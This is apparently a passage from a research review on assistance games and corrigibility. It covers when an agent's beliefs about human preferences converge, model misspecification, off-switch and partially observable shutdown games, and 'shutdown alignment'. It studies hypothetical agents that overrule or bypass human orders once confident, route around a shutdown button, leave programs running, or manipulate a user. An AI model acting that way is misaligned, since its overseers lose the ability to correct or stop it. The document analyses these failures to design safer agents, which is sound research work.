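The grocery example illustrates how much depends on the agent being right about its own uncertainty. As long as Robbie's beliefs are accurate, Δ for a rational Harriet is also her average loss each time he acts without asking. After 15 observations, she would have refused about one order in 44, and each of those would lose her 0.19 on average. She may find that acceptable in return for not being interrupted. But if his 63 observations were really three remarks, each copied into his notes 21 times, and he counted every copy as new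 evidence, he would believe that s was 0.25 when the evidence justified an s of 1. Harriet would then lose 0.083 per order, more than 40,000 times what he expected, and he would calculate that asking was not worth a moment of her time.

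## Whether beliefs about preferences settle on the truth

Robbie's copied notes made him far surer than his evidence justified, which he could have avoided by counting each remark once. But an agent can count its evidence correctly and still become certain of something false. Defenders of assistance games accept fading deference, provided the agent's beliefs become accurate as it grows confident in them. Statisticians know a good deal about when that condition holds.

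### When the truth is among the candidates

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that Bayesian beliefs converge on the truth under very general conditions, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof. The theorem assumes that the true θ is drawn from the agent's own prior and then generates a series of independent observations. As the observations accumulate, the probability the agent assigns to any neighbourhood of the true θ, however small, approaches one with probability 1. The main condition is that θ is identifiable, meaning that any two values of θ would produce observations with different frequencies.

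The theorem allows exceptions, as long as their total probability under the agent's prior is zero. This guarantee is weak if the prior is bad. An agent that starts out certain that a paperclip is worth 25 cents to Harriet meets the conditions, but it is right only if that is the true value. Miller answers that a good prior makes the exceptions negligible. If θ is a finite list of numbers and the prior gives some probability to every region of possible values, the exceptions have zero volume, but the theorem doesn't show whether a particular θ is one of them.

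If θ has infinitely many parts, there can be many exceptions even when the prior looks sensible. This complicates Russell's advice never to rule out a logically possible preference. An agent that follows this advice leaves open the whole form of Harriet's preferences, not just a few weights, so giving every possibility some probability may not be enough for its beliefs to settle on the truth.

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found conditions that guarantee convergence for a particular truth. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains, the prior must give positive probability to candidates close to the truth. Statistical tests must also be able to tell the truth from more distant candidates, given enough data. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence:

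D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is how often the person does x, and Q(x) is how often she would do it if the candidate were correct. D is zero when the two match and grows as the candidate's predictions get worse. On average, each observation adds D to the weight of evidence for the truth over the candidate.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes how fast the remaining uncertainty shrinks. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, state it for a smooth, correct model in which θ is a finite list of numbers. The posterior comes to resemble a bell curve around the best-fitting θ. Its width after n observations is proportional to 1/√n, so four times the evidence halves the width, as in the grocery example. The theorem also implies that the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated, so a range to which it gives 95 per cent probability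 contains the truth about 95 per cent of the time.

Together these theorems support the benign account of fading deference if their conditions hold. Harriet's behaviour probably fits none of those conditions well. One bad stay may change how she books the next three hotels, so her choices aren't independent, and her tastes may change while Robbie is still learning them. The most serious problem is that her true preferences may not be among the candidates Robbie considers.

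### When every candidate is wrong

An agent still becomes confident when none of its candidates is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that under suitable conditions its posterior concentrates near the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the one that predicts the data best. In their later paper, they showed that the bell curve around that candidate narrows in proportion to 1/√n, just as it would around the truth, so the agent's growing confidence doesn't show that it is right.

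The least bad answer can still be right about what matters. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a statistician who fits a curve to data can recover the right curve even if he wrongly assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Sometimes the learner is wrong only about how confident to be. Suppose Robbie estimates the value of a grocery order by averaging Harriet's remarks, and believes that each remark has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, when it is really 8. He will settle on the right value, but the range to which he gives 95 per cent probability will contain it only about 38 per cent of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart give a similar example in which the chance that the range contains the true value can be arbitrarily close to zero.

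In other cases, beliefs settle on the wrong answer. Suppose Robbie books Harriet's hotels and considers only two possibilities, that she picks the cheap room 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. He starts by treating these as equally likely. In fact she picks it 60 per cent of the time, because her choice depends on who is paying, which Robbie's model leaves out. She pays for 60 per cent of her trips herself and takes the cheap room on 90 per cent of those. Her employer pays for the rest, and she takes the cheap room on 15 per cent of them.

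Over 20 trips she picks the cheap room 12 times and the expensive one 8 times. Each cheap choice is nine times as likely under the 90 per cent candidate, so it multiplies the odds for that candidate by nine. Each expensive choice divides them by nine. The odds for "90 per cent" are now

9¹² / 9⁸ = 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1

If Harriet then orders Robbie to book an expensive room, and he treats the order as one more choice, the odds fall to 729 to 1, so he is still more than 99.8 per cent sure. More of the same evidence makes him harder to persuade. After 100 trips in the same proportions, the odds would be 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion to 1, and it would take 20 expensive choices in a row to bring them back to even.

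The error also distorts his incentive to defer. Suppose a cheap booking is worth 1 to Harriet if she wants the cheap room and −1 if she doesn't, and she never makes a mistake when he asks. Robbie expects her to refuse one booking in ten, so he puts the value of asking at 0.1. She would actually refuse four in ten, so asking is worth 0.4. If being interrupted is worth −0.2 to her, he stops asking when he should continue. On trips her employer pays for, he would then book the wrong room 85 per cent of the time.

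Beliefs may never settle, even on a wrong answer. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that under a wrong model, the posterior ends up within a set that may contain several candidates, and may never converge to a fixed distribution over them. This would happen to Robbie if Harriet had an even chance of picking the cheap room on each trip. His two candidates would fit her choices equally badly, and chance alone would decide which was ahead. After 100 trips, one kind of choice would typically outnumber the other by about ten, which is enough to give odds of roughly 3.5 billion to 1 in favor of one candidate. With many more trips, he could become just as confident in the other, so an agent can be almost certain without ever learning anything.

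### When behaviour fits more than one preference

Even a correct candidate doesn't help if the other candidates predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an extreme case, in which an observer knows nothing about how people turn preferences into behaviour. They call that step the planner, which takes a reward function and produces a course of action that reflects the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

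Suppose another traveller, Henry, always books the cheap room. He may want to save money and choose accordingly. He may want to waste money but always choose the opposite of what would achieve that. Or he may want nothing in particular and book out of habit. All three explanations predict the same bookings, so watching him for longer cannot show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so their result doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

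Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. The account on which Henry wants to waste money only adds two minus signs to the first account, one to the reward and one to the planner, so it is about equally simple. The account based on habit is close to the simplest possible.

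They also argue that any account people would consider reasonable is more complicated than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account based on habit only has to reproduce the prices, but a reasonable one also has to specify how much of each price was due to bias. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the formal results assume a reasonable programming language. But it is hard to see why the correct account of a person's motives should be the shortest.

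The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about one another's motives. An agent can't get them from behaviour alone, so its designers have to supply them. If they supply too few, the agent can't learn what people want, but a false assumption may make it confident of a wrong answer.

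Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined both sides of this problem for the standard models of human behaviour used in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions. If the person really is noisily rational, unlimited data are enough to recover her ranking of every possible course of action, as long as circumstances stay the same. If she is perfectly rational, the data generally reveal only which courses of action are best, because she never shows how she ranks the others.

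The guarantee no longer holds when circumstances change. Suppose Harriet takes a train that follows a scenic detour on half of its trips, chosen at random, and goes direct on the rest. The train is worth 5 to her on average, and the bus is worth 4. However long Robbie watches her take the train, he can't tell whether the detour is worth 10 and the direct trip 0, or the other way round, because the average is 5 in both cases. If the railway then abolishes the detour, the train is worth either 0 or 10. Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, even a slight change in how actions lead to outcomes can make the learned reward as wrong as their measure of error allows.

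Ambiguity of this kind can preserve a reason to defer. If Robbie considers the two possibilities equally likely, putting Harriet on the train without asking is worth 5 on average. If he asks, she takes the train when it is worth 10 and the bus when the train is worth 0, so asking is worth 7 on average. The incentive to defer is 2, and ten years of watching her have not reduced it. But this depends on Robbie believing that Harriet answers competently. If he thought she was just as likely to say the opposite of what she wanted, he would learn nothing from her answer and would average over his uncertainty, as predicted on Arbital.

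Seeing a person in more varied circumstances can help reveal what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that an observer can recover rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments that differ enough. Harriet's choices after the detour ended would settle Robbie's question about the train. More varied circumstances would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a person who always did the reverse of what he wanted could do so in every environment.

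Similar results hold for people's comparisons between pairs of options, which developers use to train language models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) separates three influences on a comparison: how much better one option is, how attentive the person is, and which option she would pick by default. Suppose Harriet chooses the first of two hotels on a list 73 per cent of the time. She may prefer it, or she may prefer the second by the same amount but have a strong habit of picking whatever comes first. Both explanations can fit the 73 per cent exactly, so neither a larger model nor more comparisons will distinguish them without further assumptions.

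*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers a system that may trust or distrust the judgements of several experts. The data determine the reward and the levels of trust only up to a change of scale that can reverse the sign of both. The system could therefore conclude either that the experts are reliable and want one thing, or that they are reliably wrong and want the opposite. In the paper's method, which conclusion it reaches depends on how the designers initialise the reward.

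A person may also misjudge her own experience. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model users who learn by trial and error which of several options they like. Suppose Harriet remembers half of her bad hotel stays as good ones. If 40 per cent of her stays at a hotel are good, she will remember 70 per cent as good. An observer who sees only which hotels she picks can't distinguish her from someone with an accurate memory whose hotels really are that good. Biechy and colleagues prove that the odds the observer assigns to these two explanations never change, however long the observer watches.

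They also found that intervening can reveal some biases. If a system makes one option fail several times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias will explain the failures away and keep choosing it. The test can fail to detect a bias like Harriet's, which distorts her experience at a fixed rate whatever she expects. It would also be strange for an assistant to run such a test, since few people would want Robbie to spoil their holidays to check whether they remember them correctly.

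*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds would produce the same record of a person's past but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the record must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help, but reliable statements of preference can, and a person can often just say what she wants. An agent that stops asking because it has watched someone for years may therefore be giving up the only evidence that could correct it.

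### An error the agent cannot represent

A wrong model can cause large losses. In Carey's first games, described earlier, a sign error in one game out of ten was enough to make the human lose on average, even when she could order a shutdown. Carey points out that the faulty agent's beliefs won't converge on the truth, because the agent doesn't consider the possibility of the error.

That agent decided for itself whether to obey, so Carey considered one hard-coded to shut down whenever it reaches the button and receives the order. The human can now recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown if the agent ignores her. A working agent takes the safe action, which is worth 1, and a faulty one shuts down, which is worth 0, for an average of 0.9.

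This works only while the agent can't get around the button. In the next game it can take a route on which the human has no chance to shut it down. The faulty agent takes that route, and the average is negative again. Designers could try to remove its motive by rewarding it for shutting down:

| Agent in Carey's games | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to shut down | Negative |
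| Has a hard-coded shutdown | 0.9 |
| Has a hard-coded shutdown but can avoid the button | Negative |
| Also gets a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| Instead gets compensation for shutting down; avoiding the button has a small cost | Positive |
| Gets the same compensation; avoiding the button brings a small gain | Negative |

The large reward fails because a working agent would shut down too, so nobody would benefit. Compensating the agent with the reward it expected from continuing works better, but an agent that could make even slight use of the button's parts would still have reason to avoid the button. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module whose code they can verify, and for an agent that has some small incentive to keep that module even when the rest of the agent contains serious errors.

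More evidence about θ changes nothing in these games, because the error is in something other than θ. A prior over preferences protects people only from mistakes to which it assigns some probability.

### Missing and surplus features

Milli and colleagues simulated a milder error in a robot that learns from orders. They gave the robot the wrong number of features, so it either overlooked some of what the human cared about or considered things that didn't matter to her.

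Missing features can make the robot disobey too much. A robot with surplus features was more obedient than one with the correct list. It still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and it eventually did as well as one with the correct list, because it could learn to give the irrelevant features no weight. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

Missing features lead to disobedience when they keep a robot from making sense of an order. Suppose Robbie judges hotels only by a weighted sum of price and distance. One hotel is cheap and near, another is expensive and far away, and a third is exactly halfway between them in both price and distance. Harriet orders Robbie to book the third because it has a garden. No weights can make the third hotel better than both of the others, so no preference Robbie can represent explains the order. He treats it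 as a mistake and books a different hotel. With a feature for gardens, he could have learned from the order that Harriet values them.

The robot may also be wrong about how reliable the human is. Milli and colleagues found that this error doesn't affect the behaviour of a robot that uses the weights under which her past orders are most probable. The error rescales all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. But it can change the behaviour of a robot that averages over its full posterior, because the assumed reliability affects how much the orders count relative to the prior. Averaging is the best method when the model is correct, but this dependence makes it more fragile when the model is wrong.

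A robot can test early on whether it is missing features, because a robot that uses the most probable weights should obey almost any first order. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders and check whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If the robot would have refused more than a small fraction of them, it probably lacks features, and it keeps obeying from then on. This robot earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

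Carey describes a robot that passes such a test even though its model is wrong. The human chooses repeatedly between a better action and a worse one, but the robot's model treats them as the same action, and the robot always performs the worse one. It predicts every order perfectly, so it finds nothing wrong. After the trial period it repeats the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores every order to do so. The test is still useful, since missing features are probably more common than a failure to distinguish shutdown from carrying on, but it detects only errors that make the robot's predictions worse.

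### Small changes to the game

Carey changed the agent's reward function, while the forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes the off-switch game. It drops the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human never makes a mistake, and that asking her does not reduce the reward.

Suppose an agent in a game of 100 rounds has two actions and proposes the first. The human tells it to shut down. The agent correctly concludes that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, and 99 rounds remain. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next. The post's solution is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the agent can infer that nothing else it might do is worthwhile, so it obeys.

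Human error is harder to remove in a long game. The agent may propose plans that run for many rounds, and people will probably judge those less reliably than single actions. An agent that knows this has more reason to overrule people's judgments. It could ask about one small step at a time, but 100 rounds would then mean 100 questions, and if each question lowers the payoff, an optimal agent will skip some. The post compares asking at every step to a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it rinses each plate.

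These failures are fairly mild, since the disobedient agents mostly paused or waited for more information and were unlikely to carry out a plan that the human had just rejected. The post suggests, but doesn't prove, that this may be close enough to corrigibility to prevent the worst outcomes. The suggestion seems plausible for an agent with accurate beliefs, which rejects a plan for the same reason the human did, but it is much less plausible for Carey's faulty agent.

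A commenter on the post argues that human error matters less than a wrong model of it. If the agent knows exactly how people go wrong, it can allow for their mistakes and still learn what they want. An adviser on the project connects this to fully updated deference with the example of an agent convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the agent may conclude that they are too embarrassed to admit to such a plain taste, whereas an agent that was still uncertain might have believed them.

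Skalse and Abate's results make this more worrying. Models of noisy rationality are robust to a wrong estimate of how noisy a person's choices are, but even a tiny error about how strongly the person discounts the future can lead to a learned reward whose error is at least half the maximum possible. The standard models assume that people discount at a constant rate, and much behavioural research suggests that they don't. These results are also worst cases, so the errors may usually be smaller. Skalse and Abate recommend testing learned rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other evidence.

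### When more evidence corrects the error

Robbie's mistake about the hotels would have corrected itself if he had considered the right frequency at all. Suppose he gives "60 per cent" a prior probability of only 1 per cent and splits the rest evenly between "90 per cent" and "10 per cent". The same trips now lead him to a different conclusion:

| Trips (cheap, expensive) | Belief in "90 per cent", with two candidates | Belief in "60 per cent", with three candidates |
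|---|---|---|
| 5 (3, 2) | 90% | 8% |
| 10 (6, 4) | 98.8% | 31% |
| 20 (12, 8) | 99.98% | 91% |
| 40 (24, 16) | 99.999998% | 99.98% |

With only two candidates, each batch of evidence makes Robbie more confident in the wrong one, but adding the third lets the evidence overcome a prior of 99 to 1 against the truth within 20 trips. Robbie becomes sure of how often Harriet picks the cheap room but remains unsure which room she will want on her next trip, so asking her is still worth 0.4. If he later notices that her choice depends on who is paying, asking becomes less valuable because his own guesses are better. Russell considers this kind of decline harmless.

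Designers can't list every candidate in advance, but they can have the agent check whether the candidate it favours fits the data. Bayes's rule only compares the candidates with one another, so it doesn't include this check. If Harriet picked the cheap room 90 per cent of the time, she would choose the expensive one eight or more times in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 trips. Robbie could have calculated this when his odds reached 6,561 to 1. He should then have suspected that both candidates were wrong, looked for others, and kept asking in the meantime.

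This kind of check cannot expose a wrong candidate that predicts behaviour as well as the truth does. The idea that Henry wants to waste money will fit his next thousand bookings as well as it fitted the first 20. To correct the error, either the agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as a direct statement from Henry of what he wants, or a designer has to change the agent's model. A statement helps only if the model lets the agent take it at face value.

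## Whether a human's order can still change what a confident agent does

Suppose Robbie has booked Harriet's hotels for years and is nearly certain what she likes. He proposes a booking that fits her tastes exactly, and she says no. If his model of her includes only her tastes and her occasional mistakes, he will treat the refusal as a mistake. But if it also allows that she may know things he doesn't, the refusal can change his mind.

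### Facts that only the human has

The off switch remains useful when a robot knows a person's preferences but lacks a crucial fact, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted. Suppose a booking is worth 40 to Harriet if her trip goes ahead and −60 if her client has cancelled. Clients cancel one trip in twenty, and they tell only her. Booking at once is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 60 = 35. Asking her first is worth 0.95 × 40 = 38 if she never makes a mistake, so Robbie's incentive to defer, Δ, is 3. More evidence about her tastes doesn't change Δ. Robbie can apply what it learns about her tastes to later trips, but each trip has its own chance of cancellation, so it still has this reason to ask before every booking.

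He can still lose his reason to ask her if he gains access to her information. If he could read her messages, and nine in ten cancellations appeared there, finding none would lower the chance of a cancellation from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Δ would drop to 0.3, and even a small rate of human error could then outweigh it. Developers who connect an assistant to someone's calendar and email make it more useful, but they also remove some of its reasons to ask.

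### Facts that only the agent has

An agent may also know things the human doesn't, which makes her decision less valuable. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the moves of the off-switch game but lets each player see only part of the situation. The human is perfectly rational, and there is no penalty for asking her.

In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has some code for the job, written for either the old version or the new one, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Both players know what each is worth if the code runs, and not running it is worth 0:

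| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always asks the human before acting. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 5, so she refuses and the result is 0. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 5, so she agrees. The average result across both versions is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

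The agent can do better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code. The old code earns 3 on one system and loses 1 on the other. When the agent asks about new code, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which earns 5. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best any pair of strategies can achieve without further communication. The agent bypasses a rational human even though neither player doubts what she wants, because on version 1.0 she would have refused old code that would have worked. Nayebi proved his results in an adapted version of this game. His agent, which ranks deference above its task, would always ask here and earn only 1.

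Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, and never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own. An agent that keeps gathering facts after release moves towards the second case, but it doesn't necessarily defer less at every step.

In another of their examples, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. The attempt is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice if there are few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. The programmer knows her own skill, but the assistant doesn't. An assistant that can only distinguish "few" from "more than a few" should ask when there are few and otherwise go ahead. One that can also tell "some" from "many" should go ahead only when there are many, since the attempt then helps novices and experts alike, and should ask in the other two cases.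 The better-informed assistant therefore defers more often. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

They argue that an agent that bypasses someone only when this serves her best in the model is still a concern, because the model's payoffs may leave out part of what she cares about, perhaps including her wish to be asked.

### Why a little communication can reduce deference

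In the file example, the agent could tell the human which code it had. She could then make every decision correctly, for an average of 2, and the agent could always defer to her. Full communication from the agent restores deference in general, but limited communication can reduce it.

The next table adapts an example by Garber and colleagues. The agent has one of three kinds of code, the human has one of four computers, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. Two of the losses are 0.75 instead of the original 1, because always asking would tie with the best plan for two labels if both losses were 1.

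| Her computer | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent can't describe the code at all, it should always ask. She will agree only on computer 4, where any code works, and the average result is 2.5. If the agent can attach one of two labels to its request, it is most useful to tell her whether the code is X or Y, because confusing those two is so harmful. That leaves no label for Z. If the agent asked about Z under the label for Y, she would sometimes make the wrong choice, and the average would be 3.27. Running Z without asking is slightly better, with an average of 3.29. With a third label, the agent can describe every kind of code and should once again always ask, for an average of 3.42.

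So the agent goes from always asking, to asking two-thirds of the time, and back to always asking. Garber and colleagues show that the share in the middle case can be arbitrarily small. This happens because being asked gives the human information. When the agent asks only about X and Y, she can rule out Z, which she couldn't do if it asked about everything.

People often don't treat an agent's question as evidence of what it knows. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that wants to take an item from a high shelf. The operator values the move at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a collapse, so the move is worth 49 to her on average. The robot's sensors have detected that the shelf is failing, but it can only go ahead or ask,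 and asking reduces the payoff by 100. If she doesn't take the question as a warning, she will approve because the average is positive. The robot predicts this, so it goes ahead without asking to avoid losing the 100, and the shelf collapses.

If she knew that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she would stop it at once. Asking would then be worthwhile as long as the robot thought there was at least a 12 per cent chance that she was someone who would want to stop it. She can learn this over repeated rounds, either from the accidents or because the robot asks even when it expects her to approve, so that she takes its next request seriously. Tong suggests making requests rare so that they carry more information. An agent that asks less as it learns might therefore get more careful answers, if people know why it has started asking again. The failure also depends on the robot being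 unable to drop the plan on its own, which most real systems could do.

### When no move is strong enough

In these examples the agent gives weight to the human's decision but sometimes does better without it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a robot that always waits for the human to move and can still be impossible to redirect.

In their toy-block task, described earlier, a person and a robot have two blocks left to place, and she places hers first. To finish the first shape, both blocks must go at the side. To finish the second, one goes at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot reads her move as if she were working alone, so it considers a block at the side twice as likely under the first shape. If its initial belief in the first shape is b, then after seeing that move it becomes

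b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest belief in the first shape that she can produce, however competent the robot thinks she is. It reaches one half only if b is at least one third. If the robot starts with more than two thirds of its belief in the second shape, no move gets her the first shape. If she puts her block at the side, the robot still favours the second shape, puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape and completes it by putting its block at the side.

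A robot could easily acquire such a belief during deployment. If it has seen her build the second shape nine times in ten, b is 0.1, and on the day she wants the first shape, her move raises b only to 0.18. The evidence is sound, and the robot's count of her past choices may be accurate. If she had more blocks to place, she might still change what the robot does, since each further move of the same strength would double the odds. Starting from a b of 0.01, she would need seven such moves.

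The limit comes from how the robot interprets her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative is a robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal. It assumes she chooses her move by considering how a literal-minded robot, which sometimes makes mistakes, would respond. Suppose b is 0.1 and she wants the second shape. In the version that the paper uses for its graphs, the literal robot would respond correctly 78 per cent of the time if she placed her block at the side, and 88 per cent of the time if she placed it on top, where it leaves no doubt about the shape. So she should choose the top if she wants the second shape and the side if she wants the first. A robot that reasons this way can conclude from a block at the side that she wants the first shape, whatever it believed before.

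They prove that this gives the best possible joint strategy in what they call action-separable games. In these games, every goal has at least one move that is best for that goal and no other, once the person takes the robot's response into account. With that move, the pair must also be able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. In the block task, both openings for the second shape are equally good, so she can give up one of them without doing worse. If two goals shared their best move, the robot could narrow down the possible goals but not identify the right one in one step. They leave that case to future work.

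The experiments are calculations with simulated people in the block task. The literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b) as the simulated person became more rational, while the signal-reading robot's belief approached certainty from every starting point tested. But if the robot allows for noise in her choices, its confidence still gets in the way. The last column below applies the paper's formulas to find the noisiest person who could still redirect the robot with one move. As before, β measures how unreliable she is:

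| Initial belief in the first shape | Belief after her move, read literally | Largest β at which a signal-reading robot changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.096 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0037 |

A person with β = 0.0037 would choose the worse of two moves that differed by a tenth of a block's value about once in 400 billion tries. As the imagined literal robot becomes more confident in the second shape, a person who wants that shape gains less from using the clearer opening, so only an almost flawless person would reliably choose it. Reading moves as signals removes the ceiling, but this helps a very confident robot only if it assumes that people signal almost perfectly.

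### The danger of seeing signals that nobody sent

That assumption can be harmful. Suppose each correctly placed block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1, and the person wants the second shape nine times in ten. These are the average results when the robot starts with b = 0.1 and treats her as a perfect signaller in the bottom row:

| | She builds as if alone | She signals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reads her literally | 1.8 | 1.8 |
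| Robot reads her moves as signals | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The signal-reading robot does worse with someone who isn't signalling. When she wants the second shape, she happens to start at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the first shape instead. It does better only if she signals more than 78 per cent of the time.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves a general version of this. In any game with shared payoffs, a literal robot paired with a person who is trying to teach does at least as well as a signal-reading robot paired with a person who isn't. Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on routes that 60 people had taken through small grids, where tiles of some colours lost points. Some participants were trying to teach, knowing that a learner would see their route. Even from their routes, the signal-reading robot was slightly worse than the literal one at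 working out which colours were safe, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, but having the robot estimate this for each person made no difference.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a signal-reading robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. For correction, that responsiveness seems more important than an accurate model. A person who knows how the robot interprets her actions can always get it to build either shape, but no knowledge of the literal robot will help her get the first shape from it. She has to know the signal-reading robot's convention, though, and the grid experiment suggests that designers can't count on people to follow a convention nobody has explained. An explicit order such as "build the first shape" would be safer than a signal sent by placing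 blocks, as long as the robot doesn't find a reason to disregard the order.

### Shutting down without needing the order

An agent that knew enough might shut down at the right time even if orders no longer influenced it. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever, judging by the information the human has, carrying on would be worse for her than stopping. They prove that an assistance-game agent has this property under the four conditions on the left. The right-hand column gives ways in which each could fail after release:

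| Condition | How it could fail during deployment |
|---|---|
| The agent can tell from its observations what the human values | It settles on the wrong values, or hers change |
| The agent's own decision determines whether it shuts down | It has started other programs that keep running |
| The human never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better | The agent's work becomes too complex for her to judge |
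| The agent knows everything she has observed, apart from her values | She hears of a cancelled trip and the agent doesn't |

Learning during deployment can help with the first condition if the agent's model of the human is good enough, but a confident, wrong model breaks it. More access to her information helps with the fourth. The second depends on what the agent has been doing, since Carey and Everitt count it as shut down only when everything it has set running has also stopped. The third depends mostly on the human, and the agent's learning can't guarantee it.

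None of these conditions requires the agent to be uncertain. Uncertainty matters in a separate theorem about when a shutdown-aligned agent will also follow orders. Such an agent obeys every shutdown request that actually arises, and makes sure that the human requests shutdown whenever she should, if four things hold. The agent must not shut down in every case, its decision must determine whether it shuts down, and shutting it down must do no harm on average. Finally, whenever the human might request shutdown, or might fail to request it when she should, the agent's observations must leave some chance that shutdown is the better choice. An agent that becomes certain through learning that carrying on is better no longer meets this last condition, so it can remain shutdown aligned without being guaranteed to obey.

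Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot that first manipulates its user into requesting the opposite of what she wants, and then does the opposite of what she requests. It therefore shuts down exactly when it should. But if her preferences changed so that she wanted it to obey her, it would still do the opposite of what she requested, and she would be worse off than if it had shut down. They prove that an agent can be sure never to leave her worse off than shutdown would, however her preferences and requests change, only if it obeys her and keeps her able to request shutdown when she needs to. The proof covers only changes after which she still requests shutdown when she needs to.

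An agent that reinterprets orders can also reinterpret them wrongly. In another of their examples, a person wants one of three options, and the agent can influence how she reports her choice and then correct for the distortion. If it is right about how its influence works, it scores more than two thirds on average. If it is wrong, it scores minus two thirds, which is worse than shutting down. An agent that leaves her alone and does what she asks scores two thirds in either case.

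Carey and Everitt therefore propose making obedience a constraint on the agent instead of a result of its beliefs. The agent would follow a human's shutdown order even if it was sure the order was mistaken. It would also have to preserve her ability to judge when to give that order, and avoid becoming so indispensable that shutting it down would do harm. The last two requirements depend on what she values, so designers would have to find ways to approximate them without already knowing her preferences.

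## Whether preference uncertainty can be kept from running out

An obedience constraint works no matter how sure the agent becomes. Designers who would rather rely on the incentive to defer need an agent that never finishes learning what Harriet wants, or one that acts unsure even after it has finished. When Robbie really is unsure, Harriet's answers improve what he does, but when he only acts unsure, she spends time on questions whose answers he could have predicted.

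### Preferences that keep changing

In the grocery example, Robbie's reason to ask had almost gone after 63 observations, because the order's value to Harriet, U, stayed the same while he learned about it. Suppose instead that U drifts, moving up or down before each observation by a random amount with variance q. Let P be the variance of Robbie's belief just after an observation, and r the variance of the noise in each one. The drift raises his variance from P to P + q, and the next observation lowers it to

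(P + q) · r / (P + q + r)

His uncertainty stops shrinking when this equals P, which happens when

P² + qP − qr = 0

The noise in the example has a standard deviation of 2, so r is 4. If q is 1/3, P settles at 1, and Robbie's standard deviation stays at 1 however long he watches Harriet. As long as his mean is also 1, his incentive to defer, Δ, stays at 0.083, whereas with fixed preferences it fell to 0.0000018.

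Robbie's doubt here is real, because last year's evidence no longer tells him what she wants today. How much doubt remains depends on how fast her preferences drift compared with how fast he gets evidence:

| Drift, q | Noise, r | Lasting standard deviation | Lasting Δ at a mean of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 1 | 0.083 |
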